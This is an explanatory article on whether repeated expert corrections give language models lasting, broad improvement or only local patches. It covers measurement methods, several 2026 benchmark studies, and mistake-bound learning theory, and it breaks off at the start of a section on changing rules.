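# Learning from repeated expert corrections: lasting improvement or local patches

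## What an expert correction changes and what counts as lasting improvement

In machine learning, an expert correction is feedback from a specialist who identifies the error in a single output of an AI system, supplies the right answer, or does both. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. It is still unclear whether many corrections improve the model more broadly or only fix the cases that were corrected. Researchers treat this question as part of continual learning, the ability to keep learning new things without losing old ones. Because experts' time is expensive, most experiments simulate the expert with reference answers, a program or a second model.

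Suppose a model extracts admission dates from British hospital records and reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, the American way, when the clerk meant 3 April. An expert corrects twenty such records. The model may then get those twenty right but still misread others like them. It may instead read new British records correctly. Or it may start putting the day first everywhere and misread American records that it used to get right.

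The good outcome on British records and the bad one on American records can occur together, and a test on British records alone would miss the damage. The expert knows which rule is right, but the twenty corrected British records aren't enough to identify it, because they fit "put the day first" just as well as "put the day first in British records" or "put the day first at this hospital".

Before testing, someone therefore has to define the class of inputs to which the lesson behind the correction applies. Here the class includes only dates whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which makes 132 days in the year. The other dates are not ambiguous. A model that tends to read the month first will probably still get 25/04/2026 right, since there is no twenty-fifth month, and 04/04/2026 comes out the same either way. On a test spread evenly across all British dates, the uncorrected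 model would therefore already score about 64 per cent.

A patch fixes the corrected records, and perhaps close copies of them, but leaves the rest of the class unchanged. Lasting improvement means that the system performs better on unseen inputs of the class and continues to do so after later sessions and updates. Carry-over is the change in performance on inputs of the class that nobody corrected. A regression is a case that the system got right before an update and gets wrong after it, like the American records.

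### Persistence and breadth

Saying that a model has learned a correction can mean that the change lasts or that it applies to the right inputs. Persistence is whether the change survives the end of the conversation, the next update, and the model's replacement by a new one. Breadth is whether the change affects all the inputs on which the correction should change behaviour, and no others. That range of inputs is the correction's scope.

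| | Narrow: the corrected cases only | Broad: the whole class and no further |
|---|---|---|
| **Temporary** | The expert corrects one record in a chat. The model repairs it, misreads the next one, and starts the following chat from scratch. | The expert explains in a chat that British records put the day first. The model reads every later British record correctly until the chat ends. |
| **Lasting** | A lookup table holds the right dates for twenty record numbers. Those stay right for years, and the twenty-first is still wrong. | After an update the model reads unseen British records day first and American ones month first, and still does so two updates later. |

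Chatbot users often see corrections have a broad but temporary effect. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, described writing an essay with a language model passage by passage. Its first suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, it could give good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that without a persistent update, adaptation to feedback is limited to the current dialogue.

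Sometimes a correction does not last even that long. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel an example in *Ilya Sutskever*. A user asks a coding model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, and the two can keep alternating. Patel had a similar complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which compresses a long session into a summary. Afterwards it would often undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. These are anecdotes about 2025 models, but they show that recording a change does not guarantee that it will last.

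Breadth is harder to define, and Li and colleagues offer one of the more exact attempts. They split a user's feedback into components and compare each with the original task. Let $V(x)$ be the set of responses that fully satisfy task $x$, and $V(x;c)$ the subset that also satisfies component $c$. If $V(x;c) = V(x)$, every valid response already satisfies the component, and they call it a Fix. If $V(x;c)$ is smaller but not empty, the component only narrows the choice of valid responses, and they call it a Spec. Ambiguous, conflicting or unrelated components are Null and should drive no positive update. In their example, a factual correction and a length limit are Fixes, a request for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null. Fixes go into the model's default behaviour, while a separate part of the system decides case by case whether a Spec applies.

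By this test the date correction is a Fix, since no valid reading of a British record puts the month first. The change therefore belongs in the default behaviour, but the updated model may still fail to limit it to British records, and would then misread the dates in American ones. Li and colleagues have the unmodified model assign the labels from a fixed set of criteria, so the sorting also depends on how that model applies them. One of their two benchmarks, MemoryBench, uses simulated feedback.

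### Where a correction can be kept

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit in a network influences another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model's outputs are useful. After deployment, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job changes none of them. For now, this partly protects the model, because if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach it to be racist and well-meaning users could weaken the effects of its original training.

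A chat does change the content of the context window, the text that the model processes when it produces an answer. This text includes the instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's former flagship Gemini 1.5 Pro could take about 2 million tokens, or some 25 novels by Transformer's count. A correction typed into the chat becomes part of the context window, and the model processes it together with the next record. When the chat closes, the correction and its effect are lost.

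Retrieval gets around this by storing the text elsewhere, in an external memory. A program keeps past corrections in a database, searches it when a new input arrives, and copies the closest matches into the context window. The model's weights don't change, so on its own it reads dates no better than before. The stored corrections help only if the search finds the right one and the model applies it properly. Transformer gives retrieval as the reason Claude can seem to remember a user.

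Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples, here hospital records paired with the right dates. Engineers can adjust all the weights, or they can leave the originals fixed and train a small added set, called an adapter. In the best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model replaces a matrix of original weights $W$ with $W + BA$ in its computation, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices and only they are trained. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Transformer likens adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for changing recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

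An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. When the provider moves to a new model, engineers need the original corrections to train a new adapter. Written notes are easier to transfer, though the new model may use them differently.

The same weights serve many tasks, so changing them to learn one thing can damage performance on another, which researchers call interference. In its severe form, catastrophic forgetting, new training causes a large loss of earlier abilities. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, contrast artificial networks with animals, which learn new tasks without erasing what they knew. Training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces error on the new examples, and, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, nothing in the procedure keeps them at values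 that work for the old tasks. Freezing the weights would prevent all forgetting, but it would also prevent all learning. This trade-off is usually called the stability–plasticity dilemma, a term that goes back to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

The loss is not always as sudden and complete as Transformer describes. The same article reports that developers limit it through replay, which blends old material into the new training, and by using adapters for small updates. Replay needs the old material, which a factory may not have. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch maintenance data that covered 25 product configurations over five years. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration while the older ones were still running, and industrial machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed for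 continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent relative to the alternatives, including plain fine-tuning. Those models learned from machine data without expert corrections, so the result is evidence about forgetting but not about breadth.

That leaves three ways to keep a correction after the conversation ends: storing it in external memory, model editing, which directly changes a few weights so that the model gives a specified new answer, and further training on a collection of corrections, with or without an adapter. Both ways of changing the weights also produce a model that nobody has tested in its new state. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the CoLLAS conference on lifelong learning, raised this as a problem for safety work, since many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, fixed base model.

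### The dispute over learning after deployment

People in the field disagree about how much it matters that deployed models do not learn. Patel made the best-known pessimistic case in June 2025, when he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He based this on about a hundred hours of trying to get language models to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated their work five out of ten and found no way to make them improve as his human editors had. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and expecting the next one to play well from written notes alone. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role.

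Sutskever agreed with Patel in November 2025. He argued that humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He envisions a superintelligence that, like a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old, starts out knowing little. It would learn each profession after deployment, partly by trial and error.

In a mid-February interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei*; date from Fortune, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that the gap would hold AI back much. He argued that training already gives models far broader knowledge than any person has, and that they also learn within the context window, where a million tokens can equal days or weeks of human reading. The two together may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also saw a good chance that continual learning itself would be solved within a year or two. His strongest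 example was programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a large body of code that a model can read into its context before starting work.

Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Much of the disagreement depends on whether what an employee learns in six months is written down somewhere. If it is, a long enough context window can hold it, and Amodei regards longer windows as an engineering problem. But nobody has written down a feel for what an audience likes. Patel also cited a study in which experienced developers working in repositories they already knew felt more productive with AI tools but, by his account, produced 20 per cent less. Amodei replied that the productivity gain inside Anthropic is unambiguous. Both points concern how much work gets done with the tools, not whether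 a model learns on the job. The two men do not differ much over breadth, since Patel grants that models pick up his preferences well within a session; his complaint is that they do not retain them afterwards.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the pessimism of Patel's 2025 essay on other grounds. He thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning (training by reward) would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy-to-use feature. He saw the gap between AIs and people as a matter of degree, with AIs worse at judging whether they have done something well and learning less from each piece of feedback. The second weakness matters most when an expert can supply only twenty corrections. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) partly answers Greenblatt. Patel recalled a biologist who had to decide whether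 dots on a slide were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher who replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel agreed, but argued that most jobs require many such skills, specific to a company or a context, and that AIs have no robust and efficient way to learn them.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted on an episode of the podcast No Priors about the year ahead that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed agree that the problem is soluble, but they expect the solution to come from elsewhere. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that an agent has to keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence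 and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, their training algorithm. That claim needs some caution, because the published algorithm keeps resetting a small share of little-used units to keep a network able to learn, which is a different problem from retaining what it has learned. Sutton and Javed have also founded a company, Oak Lab, based on this programme.

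As of late 2026, Douglas's prediction seems not to have come true, though "satisfying" is open to interpretation. In May, Lampinen (2026) still described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the largest gaps between humans and AI, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*. Patel's December 2025 forecast has been more accurate so far. He expected the labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but he thought human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years.

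According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory sells a platform that automatically retrains AI models. Customers connect an openly available model to their working applications and collect feedback on its output, which the platform uses for the retraining. The founders insist that people stay in control of the training. Harvey, a client, uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Investors have valued Trajectory, which has eighteen people, at $300 million. Its clients and valuation don't show whether a lawyer's correction to one contract improves the model's reading of the next, or what the model then gets wrong that it used to get right.

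## How to measure whether corrections carry over to new inputs

To find out whether a lawyer's correction to one contract improves a model's reading of the next, someone has to test the model before and after it, mostly on contracts the lawyer never saw. Four test sets can distinguish a patch, a real improvement and a harmful overcorrection, which can all look the same on a single set. The table applies the four sets to the hospital whose British records put the day first.

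| Test set | Hospital example | Score | Patch | "Day first" everywhere | Lasting improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cases | The twenty records that the expert corrected | Repair rate: share now right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unseen cases of the same class | Other British records with ambiguous dates | Carry-over: change in the share right | 0 points | +100 points | +100 points |
| Cases outside the class | American records with ambiguous dates | Regression rate: share of previously right cases now wrong | 0% | 100% | 0% |
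| Cases fixed by earlier corrections | Ward names that the expert corrected last month | Hold rate: share still right | Any value | Any value | 100% |

The percentages assume that the model initially reads every ambiguous date as month first. The unseen British records and the American records are held-out sets, so neither can be used for feedback or training. The ward names matter from the second round of corrections onwards. Continual-learning researchers call this kind of effect backward transfer, and they measure it as the change in performance on earlier tasks caused by new learning.

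Let $A_k(T)$ be the share of test set $T$ that the system gets right after $k$ corrections. If $U$ is the set of unseen cases in the class, carry-over is $A_k(U) - A_0(U)$. The starting score matters because, if unambiguous dates slip into the test, a tester who looks only at the final score will credit the expert with answers the system already had right.

If a correction changes $g$ of $n$ cases from wrong to right and $b$ from right to wrong, accuracy changes by $(g - b)/n$. A change of zero can mean that the correction fixed and broke nothing, or that it fixed thirty cases and broke thirty others. Testers therefore need to report $g$ and $b$ separately.

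Small test sets make all of these scores imprecise. With 100 cases and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 points. If a tester finds no regressions among 100 American records, the true regression rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### How fast the system learns

A learning curve plots $A_k(U)$ against the number of corrections $k$. Corrections-to-N% is the smallest $k$ on that curve at which accuracy on unseen cases reaches N per cent. Grassi (2026) built the benchmark *OCRR*, short for "online correction recovery rate", around both. It uses systems that sort short customer messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants. One of its two datasets, Banking77, has 77 intents. Grassi removed ten at random, fitted each system to the other 67, and then fed it messages from the missing ten. Whenever the system chose a wrong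 intent, a program rather than a person supplied the right one from the dataset. After every 50 messages, he measured accuracy on separate test messages, both from the ten new intents and from the 67 old ones.

These are averages over three runs on Banking77, with a correction for every error:

| System | New intents | Old intents | Corrections to 70% on new intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassi's store of labelled examples | 88.7% | 95.4% | 100 |
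| The same store, limited to the latest 100 examples | 98.8% | 1.4% | 12 |
| kNN-LM, a fixed classifier combined with a growing store | 82.3% | 96.3% | 271 |
| EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered before | 40.5% | 94.6% | Never |
| Online logistic regression | 86.7% | 0.0% | 134 |
| LoRA adapter on the text model DeBERTa-v3-large | 77.1% | 10.8% | Not reported |
| Stored examples, no updates | 0.0% | 95.7% | Never |

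Grassi's system labels a new message by a vote among the most similar stored examples. When it keeps only the latest hundred examples, it learns the new intents faster and better than anything else in the table, but it discards nearly all its examples of the old ones. Ranking systems by corrections-to-70% alone would put this version first, even though losing those examples makes it useless.

A fair comparison also requires giving each learner the same number of corrections. Under Grassi's rule, every error leads to a correction, so the worst learners get the most corrections. A simple linear classifier needed 841 corrections to reach 10 per cent on the new intents, while Grassi's own store reached 70 per cent after 100 corrections.

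Grassi tested his own system and overstates some of its results. His figures contradict his claim that it is the only one to exceed 80 per cent on new intents and 90 per cent on old ones in all six of his settings. When the program corrected only one error in ten, the store reached 65.5 per cent on the new intents of Banking77 and 63.7 per cent on those of the second dataset, CLINC150. The LoRA adapter took a single training step per correction and had no replay, and he grants that replay or larger batches might help it. The benchmark also tests only corrections that add a missing category, not those that repair a wrong rule, because the systems have never seen the new intents' labels and start at zero on them.

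Counting corrections doesn't measure how long the system takes to absorb them. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposed two measures for systems that look up documents before they answer. Correction lag is the time between the feedback and the point at which the system consistently gives corrected answers to related questions. Post-feedback performance is its accuracy on those questions after it has taken in the feedback. A model retrained monthly could do very well on post-feedback performance and still have a lag of weeks.

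Bang and colleagues measured lag more loosely in their experiments than they had defined it. They timed how long each system took to be ready for the next question after an update, whether or not its answers then improved. By this measure, a program that saved every correction but never retrieved one would have almost no lag. Post-feedback performance has a different weakness, because it includes what the system already knew. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the three systems that received feedback scored between 75.5 and 76.8 per cent before receiving it. Bang and colleagues therefore also report the gain, which was largest for PatchRAG, their own method of storing corrections outside the model.

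### FD-SCoPE as a worked example

Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of whether corrections carry over to new inputs in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026). Their system, FD-SCoPE, answers doctors' questions about a table of 159 records from cancer trials. Many answers depend on information that the table implies but does not list, such as which platinum drug a treatment included or which protein a drug targets. FD-SCoPE first selects the relevant trials with a database query. It then works out the missing information for each trial, using a short program if it has a suitable one and otherwise having a language model go through the rows.

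The system uses corrections to add to its stock of programs. It groups corrected values by the type of question and the table column they depend on, and a language model writes a program that reproduces them. If there are at least six distinct values, the system sets 30 per cent of them aside and accepts the program only if it gets at least 90 per cent right in both parts. A program that has only memorised its examples should fail this check. For look-up questions, where nobody could predict an unseen value from the others, the system instead fits a program to all the values and requires 95 per cent agreement.

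Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested FD-SCoPE on 1,500 questions in 31 families, such as dosing schedule or trial size. They used a random fifth of each family for feedback, 299 questions in total, and held out the other 1,201. No clinician took part, so a program supplied reference answers in place of an expert's corrections. FD-SCoPE built 24 programs from these answers. The researchers then froze everything it had learned and tested it on the held-out questions.

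The average F1 score rose from 77.9 to 84.9 per cent, a gain of 7.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.6). F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of returned values that are right and recall $R$ is the share of right values that the system returned. The system had also stored 72 approved queries for selecting trials, but its selection did not improve, so the gain came from working out the values.

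The main score treats equivalent labels as equal, and on that score the system gained 7 points. It gained 15 points when only the exact form of the reference answer counted as correct, so the corrections had also taught it which labels to use.

To test whether the programs had stored answers about particular trials, Roy Choudhury and colleagues repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1 to 90.5 per cent. With corrections from all the trials, accuracy on those same values was 91.9 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on corrections from the same trials.

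This is good evidence that the corrections carried over to new trials, but weaker evidence that they carry over to new drugs, because several trials can test the same drug. A program that just lists nivolumab as a PD-1 inhibitor gets every nivolumab trial right. A stricter test would keep some drugs out of the corrections entirely.

### What the average hides

The seven-point average describes few of the 31 families well. Ten improved by more than a point, twenty changed by less than a point, and one collapsed. The last column below shows each family's change multiplied by its share of the 1,201 questions.

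| Family | Unseen questions | F1 before | F1 after | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing schedule | 31 | 21.0% | 93.1% | +1.9 points |
| Primary endpoint type | 54 | 62.1% | 91.5% | +1.3 points |
| Trial size band | 42 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 |
| Endpoint role | 46 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Anti-VEGF agents | 17 | 100.0% | 5.9% | −1.3 points |

Six families, with 210 questions in total, contributed 7.8 points to the average, more than the whole gain, because F1 fell by about one point on the remaining 991 questions. Most of those remaining questions had little room to improve. Of the twenty families that barely changed, nineteen had started at 85 per cent or higher. The other was endpoint role, whose questions are unclear about which endpoint is meant.

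Before any feedback, FD-SCoPE correctly answered every question about anti-VEGF agents, which are drugs that stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. After feedback, it reused a program it had learned for a neighbouring family, and its score on these questions fell to 5.9 per cent. The questions make up only 1.4 per cent of the test, so the drop took just 1.3 points off the average. A clinic that mostly asks about these drugs would have been much better off without the update.

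Counting the questions that scored higher or lower shows more of the damage than the average F1 does. After the feedback, 176 questions scored higher and 33 lower. One right answer and sixteen wrong ones would give this family's F1 of 5.9 per cent on seventeen questions, so it probably accounts for about half of the 33. When the corrections came from only half of the trials, nearly as many questions scored higher (172), but almost twice as many scored lower (63). The average F1 was only 1.5 points lower than with all the corrections.

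Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should review each learned program's validation record before approving it, but this may not be enough. The program that ruined the anti-VEGF answers had presumably worked well on its own family of questions, so its validation record would have looked fine. Someone would have had to run it on questions outside that family to catch the problem.

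The experiment tests the system once before feedback and once after, so it gives no learning curve. A related test gives a rough one by varying how many approved examples the system could draw on, using questions about values that the table does list. Accuracy was 56.0 per cent with no examples, 56.0 with a tenth of them, 56.3 with a quarter, 57.7 with half and 62.0 with all. Someone who stopped at half would have concluded that the examples hardly helped. Each figure comes from 300 questions and has a margin of about five points, so part of the rise from half to all may be chance.

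FD-SCoPE's developers had access to the benchmark while they built the system, used a single table and ran each version once. They reported no separate score for the 299 corrected questions and did not test a second round of corrections, so their evaluation lacks two of the four test sets.

### How far the test is from the correction

A high score on unseen cases is weak evidence that corrections carry over if those cases closely resemble the corrected ones. The easiest test repeats the same task. A paraphrase is slightly harder, a new case under the same rule is harder still, and a new kind of task is the hardest.

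Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) used the easiest method in *Learning on the Job*. Their AI agent handled customer service for a bank in τ-bench, a benchmark where a second model plays the customer and a program checks whether the bank's database ends up in the right state. The agent had to search about 700 documents for the bank's rules. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions from the benchmark's solutions, not from an expert. It then wrote a rule to an external memory in the form "when the customer does this, do that".

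Over the four rounds, Mistral Large succeeded in 17.0 per cent of its attempts with the Spark memory system and 6.4 per cent without it. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 39.7 per cent with Spark and 24.8 per cent without it. Tablan and colleagues, who ran the test, work for The Memory Company and built Spark.

From the second round on, though, the memory could already contain the solution to the current task. The agent had instructions to copy the correct actions word for word, including product names and amounts, and to leave out only the customer's personal details.

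Tablan and colleagues deny that the memory merely caches answers. They argue that the agent has to recognise the situation each rule describes, and that the simulated customer behaves a little differently every time. They also point out that one model can use another's memory. Mistral Large reached 28.9 per cent with rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. But it used them on the same 97 tasks, so this result doesn't show that the rules help with new tasks.

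The study does not separate recall from reuse across tasks, but its first round offers some evidence. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the end of that round its memory held lessons from most of the other tasks. If those lessons had carried over, the agent should already have done clearly better than the version without memory, but the difference was small. Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with memory and 6 without, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 with memory and 22 without. By the fourth round, they solved 23 and 48 with memory. Tablan and colleagues agree that the effect across tasks looks weak, and suspect that the benchmark's tasks have too little in common. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reusing stored solutions on the tasks they were written for, which would still help a bank whose customers keep having the same problems.

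The study is also useful for its treatment of the hold rate, the probability that the agent solves a task in one round given that it solved it in the round before. With corrections, Mistral Large had a hold rate of 65 per cent. This looks as if it lost a third of what it had learned, but the version without memory, which had learned nothing, scored 61 per cent. Some tasks are simply easy every time. If an agent without memory solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected hold rate is

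$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Suppose a model without memory always solves two tasks out of ten and has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of the other eight. Its success rate is 28 per cent, but its hold rate, the share of tasks solved in one round that it solves again in the next, is $2.08/2.8$, or 74 per cent. A hold rate with memory should therefore be compared with the hold rate without it. For Mistral Large, the four-point difference is well within the margin of error. For Claude Sonnet 5, the hold rate was 83 per cent with memory and 70 per cent without, which is better evidence that the corrections lasted from one round to the next.

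A stricter measure of reliability can miss learning altogether. One τ-bench measure counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all four rounds, so an agent that fails once, receives the correction and then succeeds three times scores zero on that task. Mistral Large scored 3.1 per cent on this measure both with and without the memory.

Bang and colleagues tested paraphrases. The feedback and the test questions shared an underlying intent but few words, so a simple keyword search would often fail. A system can still pass by matching the question to a stored answer by meaning, without having learned any rule. Grassi's test is only a little harder, since customers with the same intent tend to write similar messages. FD-SCoPE had to apply the same rule to new cases, because its questions covered different selections of trials. It was never tested on a new kind of question, because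 the corrections included every kind.

*MORSE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a new kind of task. It improves a program that decides which frames of a video to keep and which to show to a fixed video model when someone asks a question. An editor, Claude Opus 5.5, studies the wrong answers on training questions, searches the research literature for ideas and rewrites the program. Reference answers show where the system failed and the editor devises the repair, so again there is no human expert.

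The editor worked only with multiple-choice questions, but the improved program also raised accuracy from 64.1 to 71.6 per cent on StreamBench, where the model has to write its own answers. On driving videos, a subject missing from the training questions, the improved program reached 67.1 per cent, against 58.6 for the video model alone. This second comparison doesn't measure carry-over, because Zhang and colleagues did not report the original program's accuracy on those videos.

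### Controls

A system may do better after feedback for reasons unrelated to the feedback. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) compared retries with and without feedback. Thirteen openly available models each served as both student and teacher on visual puzzles and problems in mathematics, programming and linguistics. The student had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, the teacher explained the mistake, under instructions not to reveal the answer. In the control condition, the student saw its earlier attempts and tried again without an explanation.

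| Problems | Gain from retries alone | Gain with the best teacher | Retries as a share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.7 points | 36.9 points | 56% |
| Programming | 17.8 points | 35.1 points | 51% |
| Linguistics | 7.6 points | 17.6 points | 43% |
| Visual puzzles | 11.6 points | 23.1 points | 50% |

Roughly half of the improvement occurred without a teacher, and even this comparison favours feedback, because Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each student. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found that having a model criticise its own work often added little to plain retries, even though a model can sometimes find a mistake in a solution that it could not have produced.

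The choice of student explained between 77 and 97 per cent of the variation in gains, while the choice of teacher explained at most 12 per cent. If a model fails to improve after expert corrections, the cause may therefore be the model rather than the corrections. All the teachers were models, however, so the result may not hold for human experts.

Each student retried only the problem it had just got wrong, so these gains are not carry-over. But the same control also works for measuring carry-over. A tester can run the uncorrected system twice on the held-out set and count how many answers change between runs.

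Tablan and colleagues needed such a control for one of their main results. They report that corrections enabled Mistral Large to solve 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. They chose these 84 tasks because the version without memory failed them, so its score on them is zero by definition. A second run without memory would probably have solved a few by luck.

Testers also need to freeze what the system has learned before they measure carry-over. If the system keeps receiving feedback during the test, it learns from the first test cases, which then help it with later ones and no longer count as unseen. Roy Choudhury and colleagues froze both the programs and the stored queries. Tablan and colleagues let the memory grow in their main experiment to follow learning from round to round, and froze it when they swapped memories between models. Grassi got a full learning curve without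 this problem by stopping every 50 messages to test on a separate set.

A random split between feedback and test cases can leave near-duplicates on both sides. If one clerk wrote half of the hospital's records, a model might learn that clerk's habits and appear to have learned the British date format. Splitting by source keeps all of a clerk's records on the same side. FD-SCoPE's second experiment split by trial. Zhang and colleagues split by video, with 780 training questions about 370 videos and 388 validation questions about 182 others. They also compared video identifiers, links and image fingerprints to find overlaps with the final tests, and blocked the editor from looking up the benchmarks online.

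MORSE is most useful here for its separate counts of corrected and broken cases. Zhang and colleagues give them for each of the seven updates that MORSE accepted while it was trying to improve accuracy. Added together, with some questions counted in more than one update, they are:

| Questions | Corrected | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that an update was meant to fix (218) | 74 | None possible, as all were wrong before |
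| Other training questions | 44 | 78 |
| Validation questions (388) | 68 | 27 |

The updates fixed about a third of their targets, and on the other training questions they broke more than they corrected. In the third round, for example, an update added a tool for recognising brief hand movements. It fixed 6 of its 21 targets, but among the other training questions it corrected 1 and broke 7, so its net effect on the training set was zero. Zhang and colleagues think that evidence added for one type of question can mislead the model on another.

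The net gain was 10.6 points on the validation questions and 5.1 on the training questions, partly because MORSE used the validation questions to decide which updates to keep. Only 13 of 121 proposed updates passed that test. On three benchmarks that played no part in the selection, the same updates brought gains of 6.5 to 7.6 points. The question sets differ in difficulty, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the usual pattern in which a set used to choose between updates overstates the gain. Anyone who uses a held-out set to decide which corrections to keep therefore needs a second, untouched set to measure the result.

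## How many corrections a class of inputs needs in theory

A learning curve shows how many corrections one system needed. Mistake-bound learning, a branch of learning theory, establishes how few a better learner could have needed in simple cases. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, described the standard setting. Inputs arrive one at a time, the learner answers yes or no, and an expert then tells it whether it was right. One fixed rule determines all the right answers, but an opponent may choose the inputs and their order. The learner's score is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force.

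When a question has only two possible answers, telling the learner that its answer is wrong also tells it the right one, so every mistake brings one correction. The expert in these proofs is a mathematical assumption, not a person, and the proofs at first assume that the expert is never wrong.

### Memorising and learning

Suppose there are 10,000 distinct inputs. A learner that stores every answer and guesses on new inputs will make about 5,000 mistakes the first time through and none if the same inputs return. Its repair rate is 100 per cent and its carry-over is zero.

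Now give the learner a list of 1,024 candidate rules, one of which is right. The halving algorithm keeps every rule that agrees with all the answers so far, and it answers each new input by a majority vote among them. It makes at most 10 mistakes, and Littlestone's proof is short:

1. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules voted for the wrong answer.
2. The correction contradicts those rules, so the learner deletes them. One mistake leaves at most 512 rules, two leave at most 256, and $k$ mistakes leave at most $1{,}024/2^k$.
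3. The right rule agrees with everything the expert says, so the learner never deletes it and at least one rule always remains.
4. Therefore $1{,}024/2^k \geq 1$, which means $k \leq \log_2 1{,}024 = 10$.

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the proof, so the limit is the same for ten thousand inputs and ten billion. But the limit depends on the vote. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a learner that follows one surviving rule at a time can make $n - 1$ mistakes with $n$ rules, or 1,023 here, because each mistake may eliminate only the rule the learner was following.

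The memoriser and the halving algorithm both use every answer they have received, but they differ in their list of candidate rules. A list of every possible way to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions would contain $2^{10{,}000}$ rules, and the limit would rise to 10,000 mistakes. Half of the rules that fit the past answers would give yes for any new input and half would give no, so the vote would always tie and the algorithm could only guess. Corrections carry over to new inputs only if the learner starts with some reason to favour certain rules over others.

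The length of the list is only a rough guide to the difficulty. If each of the 1,024 rules gives a yes for only one input, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake. Cut-off rules, such as "flag every reading above a certain value", can be far harder. They have only one unknown number, but if it can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, the number of mistakes has no finite limit. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) explains that the opponent can keep presenting the midpoint of the range where the cut-off might still lie and declaring the learner's answer wrong, because half the range always remains. A learner that chooses the order of the inputs makes at most two mistakes on the same rules. Cut-offs are also easy to learn from randomly drawn inputs, as *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes.

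A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't determine when they happen. Littlestone's opponent could repeat one input a million times before choosing one the learner cannot yet answer correctly, so a long run of right answers doesn't prove that the learner will make no more mistakes.

Random inputs allow a stronger conclusion. A rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of inputs gets 200 random inputs right with probability at most $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.000035. Even if 1,023 of the candidates are that bad, the chance that any of them gets all 200 right is below 4 per cent. After 200 random cases, the rules still on the list are very probably at least 95 per cent accurate. But the expert has to check all 200 cases, including those the system got right.

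### When no rule is right or the right rule changes

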